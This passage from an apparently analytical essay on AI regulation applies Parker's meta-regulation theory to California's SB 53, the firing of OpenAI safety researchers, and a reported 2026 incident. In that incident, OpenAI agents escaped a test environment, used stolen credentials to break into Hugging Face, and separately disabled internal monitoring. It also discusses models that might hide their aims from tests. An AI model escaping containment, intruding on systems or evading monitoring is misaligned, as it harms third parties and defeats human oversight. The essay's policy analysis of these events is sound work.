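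Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates on the investigation to the person who used it. Every quarter, they must share the disclosures with officers and directors, except any whom the employee has accused. In Parker's terms, the channel lets a complaint get past an unsympathetic manager, although the people who receive it still work for the company or sit on its board.

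### The dismissals at OpenAI

In October 2026 a dispute at OpenAI raised the question of what protection safety staff have when they deal with outsiders. In *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, an Associated Press story, Chan (2026) reports that the company confirmed on October 9 that it had fired Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. In July, OpenAI had revealed that a group of its AI agents had escaped a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a hub for sharing AI models. OpenAI brought in an independent nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, METR, which investigated and published a detailed report in late August.

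Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter from Korbak, Wang and Balesni to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, describes him as METR's technical point of contact for the investigation. The three deny being the source of a press leak and say that Balesni removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. They fear that OpenAI's communications about the dismissals have made former colleagues afraid to do what had been a normal part of the job, such as disagreeing openly and drawing on outside experts. Balesni believes that OpenAI fired them for putting safety above its near-term corporate interests.

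OpenAI said an investigation found the three had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It called this a breach of trust and said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". A company has good reasons to control such information, especially after a break-in, when details of a security flaw could help the next attacker. But Chan reports that OpenAI was not more specific about why it fired them. The researchers describe the rules as unclear, and outsiders cannot tell who is right without seeing the policies and what the three shared.

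SB 53 would be hard for the researchers to use even if their account is right. Their work on evaluations and incident investigation probably made them covered employees. But talking to METR is not a protected disclosure under SB 53, because METR is neither a government authority nor a colleague with power to correct the problem. To use the law's favourable burden of proof, the researchers would have to show that something else they did, such as warning a manager about a catastrophic risk, contributed to the dismissals. The reason Korbak says he was given does not fit that description.

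His case also exposes a gap in the statute: large developers must disclose how far outside evaluators were involved, but the whistleblower section doesn't protect employees who answer an evaluator's questions. If staff come to think they could be fired for answering frankly, an evaluator may have formal access to the company and still learn little. Under Parker's account, staff would need clear rules, known in advance, about what they may share, and a way to contest a dismissal before someone other than the managers who ordered it.

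Politicians outside California's system also took up the matter. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* that twenty Democrats in the House of Representatives wrote to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asking him to protect whistleblowers and keep a pause on the company's models in place until independent oversight exists. The letter puts public pressure on OpenAI but does not oblige it to comply.

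## How the state judges self-regulation and corrects its own rules

Outsiders can object to how a company regulates itself, but someone with legal power has to decide whether the result is good enough. In Parker's account, the regulator makes that decision, which involves judging the law as well as the company.

### The triple loop

In the ninth chapter of *The Open Corporation*, Parker argues that corporate irresponsibility is partly a failure of legal institutions, which lack ways to engage with how companies govern themselves. The triple loop is her remedy. A warehouse with its own speed limit for forklifts shows how it works:

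1. A driver speeds, and the manager retrains him. The company has fixed a breach and left its rule alone.
2. Drivers now obey the limit, but forklifts keep hitting people at blind corners. The company questions its rule and builds separate walkways.
3. The company evaluates the change and reports the results to the safety regulator. The regulator compares them with reports from other warehouses and sees that speed limits alone do not make workplaces safe, which was the law's aim. It then revises the regulations to require walkways.

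Management writers use "triple loop learning" differently from Parker. In Simon Fraser University's *Triple loop learning*, the third loop is an organisation's examination of its own values and purpose. Parker's third loop involves the state, so a company cannot complete it alone.

To do its part, the regulator needs information, including from companies whose plans are failing. It also needs enough expertise to tell a safe warehouse from one that under-reports injuries. And it needs a credible final sanction, because otherwise a company could report bad results every year without changing anything.

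### What the AI laws give the state

Under California's SB 53, most of the information goes to the state's Office of Emergency Services. According to AGORA's copy of the statute, large developers must give the office summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models. They do this every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. Developers must also report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell the police or another appropriate authority.

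The statute recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, or alters or removes them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, causing death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Behaviour in a test designed to elicit such deception does not count.

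Only the last of these can catch a warning sign before anyone suffers harm.

The office must review developers' incident reports and, from January 1, 2027, send the legislature and the governor an anonymised annual report. But SB 53 does not require it to judge whether a developer's framework is adequate. The office also has no power to demand the full assessment behind a developer's summary, so it would have to base any judgement on the summary alone.

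SB 53's sanctions are modest. The maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is 0.2% of the annual revenue at which a company becomes a "large" developer. New York allows up to $3 million for repeat violations, according to Bloomberg Government's *New York’s RAISE Act Is the Blueprint for AI Regulation to Come*. SB 53 does not empower the state to stop a release or withdraw a model, so it lacks the kind of sanction found at the top of the enforcement pyramid.

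SB 53 includes a procedure for correcting itself. By January 1, 2027, and annually after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". It must consider the views of academics, industry, the open-source community and government. This should help the law keep covering the right companies and models. However, the department does not have to review the definition of a critical safety incident, so the state could still be unaware of what those companies' models were doing.

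Other states have also learned from California. IAPP's *The new frontier* reports that New York amended its RAISE Act in March 2026 to align it with SB 53, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) finds that the Illinois law closely mirrors both. Copying saves legislators time and spares companies conflicting duties, but it can spread one state's mistakes to the others.

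### Whether a framework is good enough

Unlike California and New York, Illinois mandated annual audits by independent third parties, starting in 2028. Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026) notes that OpenAI endorsed the Illinois bill after opposing similar efforts.

California then passed two laws on outside checks of AI in 2026. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) describes SB 813 as a framework for independent verification organisations, which can assess AI systems for safety and risk. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors, who assess compliance with state law, and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (WilmerHale, 2026) says that California, like Connecticut and Virginia, has a state-recognised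 AI auditing framework.

Checking whether a company followed its framework is easier than checking whether the framework was any good. The table separates the two checks, and the entries in its last column are inferences from what each provision requires.

| Provision | Tests whether the company followed its framework | Tests whether the framework is good enough |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 penalty for breaking one's own framework | Yes | No |
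| SB 53 summaries of internal-use risk | Partly, if they reveal a missed step | They supply evidence, but nobody has a duty to judge it |
| SB 53 incident reports | Partly | Indirectly, usually after harm |
| Illinois audits | An audit can do this | Only if the auditor applies a standard from outside the company |
| SB 813 verification organisations | They could | Most directly, since they can review a model's risks and recommend changes |
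| AB 1405 auditor registry | It makes such checks more trustworthy | No |

SB 813 comes closest to supplying the missing judgment of developers' self-regulation, but it will take time. California Governor Newsom's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), signed on September 18, gives the state until May 1, 2027 to publish criteria for verification organisations. Newsom also asks officials to study whether developers should have to get their frameworks independently verified, which suggests that the new law does not already require it. Lawmakers who want mandatory audits are still learning what evaluators do, according to News From The States' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026).

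### The Hugging Face incident

The incident that led to the OpenAI dismissals was also the first serious test of SB 53's requirements for reporting to the state. California later filed a complaint alleging that about 700 of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, in an intrusion lasting roughly two and a half days.

OpenAI voluntarily announced the incident on July 21. The state said the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, as Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. That conclusion is understandable under the law's definition, since nobody died or was injured and the damage was far below $1 billion. The provision on deception is the closest fit, but the agents were in a cybersecurity evaluation, and lawyers could dispute whether OpenAI had designed the evaluation to elicit deception. State Senator Scott Wiener,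 who wrote SB 53, said Newsom should have signed his stricter earlier bill, SB 1047.

On August 21, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had lobbied against the year before. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, reports that the company wanted developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and evaluation. Its proposed definition covered conduct that could "bypass a third party’s security controls" and compromise confidential information. That would cover another incident like the one involving Hugging Face, but it might not cover a model that disabled monitoring inside its own developer's systems. In October, OpenAI reported that its internal agents had been able to disable such monitoring.

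The request might also have benefited OpenAI commercially. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes an executive, Darren Kimura, who thought smaller competitors might struggle to absorb the cost of such safeguards. A rule can protect both the public and an incumbent, so the amendment could be a good one whatever OpenAI's motive, but that motive is a reason for someone else to draft the definition.

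In his September order, Newsom addressed the same gap by asking officials to consider adding a range of loss-of-control incidents to the reporting duty, placing verification organisations inside developers' labs, and requiring a "kill switch" for frontier models. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) describes the order as reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed two years earlier.

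Attorney General Rob Bonta announced an investigation in September, served OpenAI with a subpoena on September 30 and sued on November 16. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) lists the legal grounds as California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and public nuisance, which concerns interference with rights that a community shares. The state relied on these general laws rather than SB 53, its specialised AI law, which had not required OpenAI to report the incident.

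Those laws offer remedies that SB 53 lacks. The state wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and surrender any profits from the alleged violations. It also seeks $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. The California Attorney General's Office argues in *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from OpenAI's "unsafe experiments".

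The complaint also alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. If most of those incidents also fell below SB 53's threshold, that law did not require the company to report them to the state. An investigation can uncover such information, but it is a slow and adversarial way for a regulator to learn about an industry's problems.

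OpenAI disputes the state's account of its conduct. In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, Boone (2026) quotes a company spokesperson who said the suit appeared to single OpenAI out over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified. He pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published and the safeguards it had strengthened. The court has not yet decided whether the state's allegations are true.

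### Whether California is giving up on meta-regulation

On November 18, two days after the lawsuit, California Governor Newsom released recommendations for changing the law. Under the plan, the state would write baseline safety rules for the whole industry. Companies would undergo independent safety testing throughout training, development and deployment, and would have to report more incidents. They would also need verified procedures for shutting down their models, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The state could also cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

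These are proposals, and Newsom leaves office in January. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that his successor, Xavier Becerra, has pledged to move quickly on legislation.

There is a good case that the proposals abandon meta-regulation. Under SB 53, a company decides how much danger is too much, and the state holds it to that decision. If the state sets the standard instead, it is regulating the company's conduct directly. The cap on recursive self-improvement shows this change most clearly, because it could stop a company regardless of how good its internal controls are. Newsom defended the plan by criticising a federal approach that lets "the fox" guard "the henhouse", which is hard to reconcile with a belief in supervised self-regulation.

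The best argument on the other side is that Parker wants the triple loop to show regulators whether the law is achieving its substantive aims, which would be pointless if they could never act on the answer. An incident exposed a gap in California's law, and within four months the state had proposed a correction. Under the proposal, companies could still write their own frameworks above the baseline, while independent testers would judge whether those frameworks worked. A shutdown power would provide the credible final sanction that the existing law lacks.

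The second case is stronger for most of the package, as long as the baseline stays a minimum. If it grew into a detailed manual for training and testing models, there would be little self-regulation left for the state to regulate. The cap is direct regulation, so the argument for it has to rest on the danger of the technology. Even on the favourable reading, California completed the loop largely by accident, because the state was reacting to a disclosure that OpenAI chose to make, and SB 53's own reporting system would not have caught the incident. The governor's announcement also lists no new right for employees or the public to challenge a framework, so Parker's complaint about dealings between one regulator and one firm would still apply, even though an auditor would also be involved.

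Eight days before the recommendations appeared, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, published a defence of SB 53's approach. *Trust but Verify* (2026), by Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and colleagues, takes its title from a phrase in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Singer also helped to write. It describes an "evidence dilemma" in which legislators who act too early may entrench rules that do not work, and those who wait may leave society exposed to serious risks. The paper argues that SB 53 eases this dilemma by trusting companies, which have much of the expertise, to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them. Government bodies then verify the companies' claims, and legislators can use the findings in later laws.

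The argument for gathering evidence is sound, but the Hugging Face incident is a problem for it. SB 53 was designed to produce evidence about AI risk, yet it did not require a report of one of the year's most informative failures. The law also relies much more on trusting developers than on verifying what they say. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues accept that it is only a first step. They want stronger evaluation, sufficient reporting of serious incidents and a response to recursive self-improvement, all of which the governor's recommendations address. The sharper disagreement is over who should set the standards.

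California could decide standard by standard how much freedom to leave companies. It could require an executive risk officer and internal audits now, since other industries have long used both and most developers' frameworks lacked them in late 2025. It could leave companies more freedom over the tests for dangerous capabilities, because a rule written today might soon be obsolete.

### The lesson of bank regulation

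Independent verification may still fail if the verifiers make the same mistakes as the companies. Before the 2008 financial crisis, regulators in several countries let large banks use their own risk models to calculate how much capital they needed to absorb losses. The reasoning, much like SB 53's, was that the banks knew their business better than any official did. In June 2007 Britain's Financial Services Authority approved this approach for Northern Rock, a mortgage lender. The bank announced a higher dividend the following month, and in September its customers queued to withdraw their savings. The models measured the risk that borrowers would default, but the bank failed because it could no longer borrow the money it needed to fund its loans.

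A regulator can catch such a mistake at one bank by comparing that bank with the others, but when many banks share a mistaken assumption, the comparison gives false reassurance. Cristie Ford, a Canadian legal scholar, examined this problem in *Principles-Based Securities Regulation in the Wake of the Global Financial Crisis* (2010). The paper is about a close relative of meta-regulation, in which regulators set broad principles and leave firms to work out the details. One danger she identified was groupthink in an industry with too much discretion.

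Ford nevertheless defended the approach. She argued that regulators need enough staff, information and expertise to act as a counterweight to industry, and that they must deal with the complexity of the markets they oversee. She also called for more diversity among regulators and participation by independent-minded stakeholders. On this view, the crisis discredited regulators who deferred to firms' judgment without the means to question it. Her argument is persuasive, but it implies that meta-regulation is much more expensive than it first appears. If a government lets companies regulate themselves to save money, its regulators will probably lack the means to question firms' judgment, as they did before the crisis.

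AI developers already seem to share some errors. Constantin reports that Anthropic and Meta disclosed breakouts similar to OpenAI's within days of its announcement. Each company had its own safety policies, yet models at all three got out of environments that were supposed to contain them. Because an industry consensus can be wrong, SB 53 may encourage shared errors by requiring frameworks to address how they incorporate "industry-consensus best practices".

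A regulator that sees reports from every company can notice patterns that no single company can see, but only if companies have to report their near misses. Independent verifiers could also help, although they may come from the same small pool of experts as the developers' own staff. One of the Carnegie report's writers has since joined California's Office of Emergency Services, another has joined Anthropic, and a member of the report's advisory group has moved to OpenAI. Such moves give regulators expertise they badly need, but also make it more likely that the people checking an assumption learned it in the same place as the people who made it.

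### Learning when one failure could be catastrophic

The warehouse regulator in the earlier example improved its rules after injuries. Each accident was small enough for the company and the state to learn from it and prevent the next. SB 53 deals with catastrophes, and the system has failed at its main purpose if the state corrects its rules only after one happens.

The state can correct its rules partly by learning from smaller failures. After the July intrusion, Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets. Nobody was hurt, but the incident exposed weaknesses in both OpenAI's containment and California's law. If companies had to report every serious escape from a test environment, the state could learn from dozens of such events without waiting for a disaster. Officials would need a way to sort the important reports from the trivial ones, because they could miss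 a warning among many reports of minor incidents.

Some catastrophes may give no such warning. A model might help someone make a biological weapon the first time anyone asks, and a model that conceals its aims might behave well in every test until it has a chance to act on them. For risks like these, the state has to act on tests, expert judgment and theoretical argument before it has a record of failures, and it will sometimes restrict a model that would have been safe. The need to act this early is the best argument for independent testing before release and for the power to cap recursive self-improvement. It also makes the evidence dilemma harder, because the catastrophe could happen before the state has better evidence.

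Emergency shutdown falls between prevention and learning from failure. It could limit the damage from a model that has begun to cause harm, but only if someone notices in time and the model is still running where the company can reach it. The California governor's September order refers to AI agents that hacked other companies, sometimes "undetected for months".
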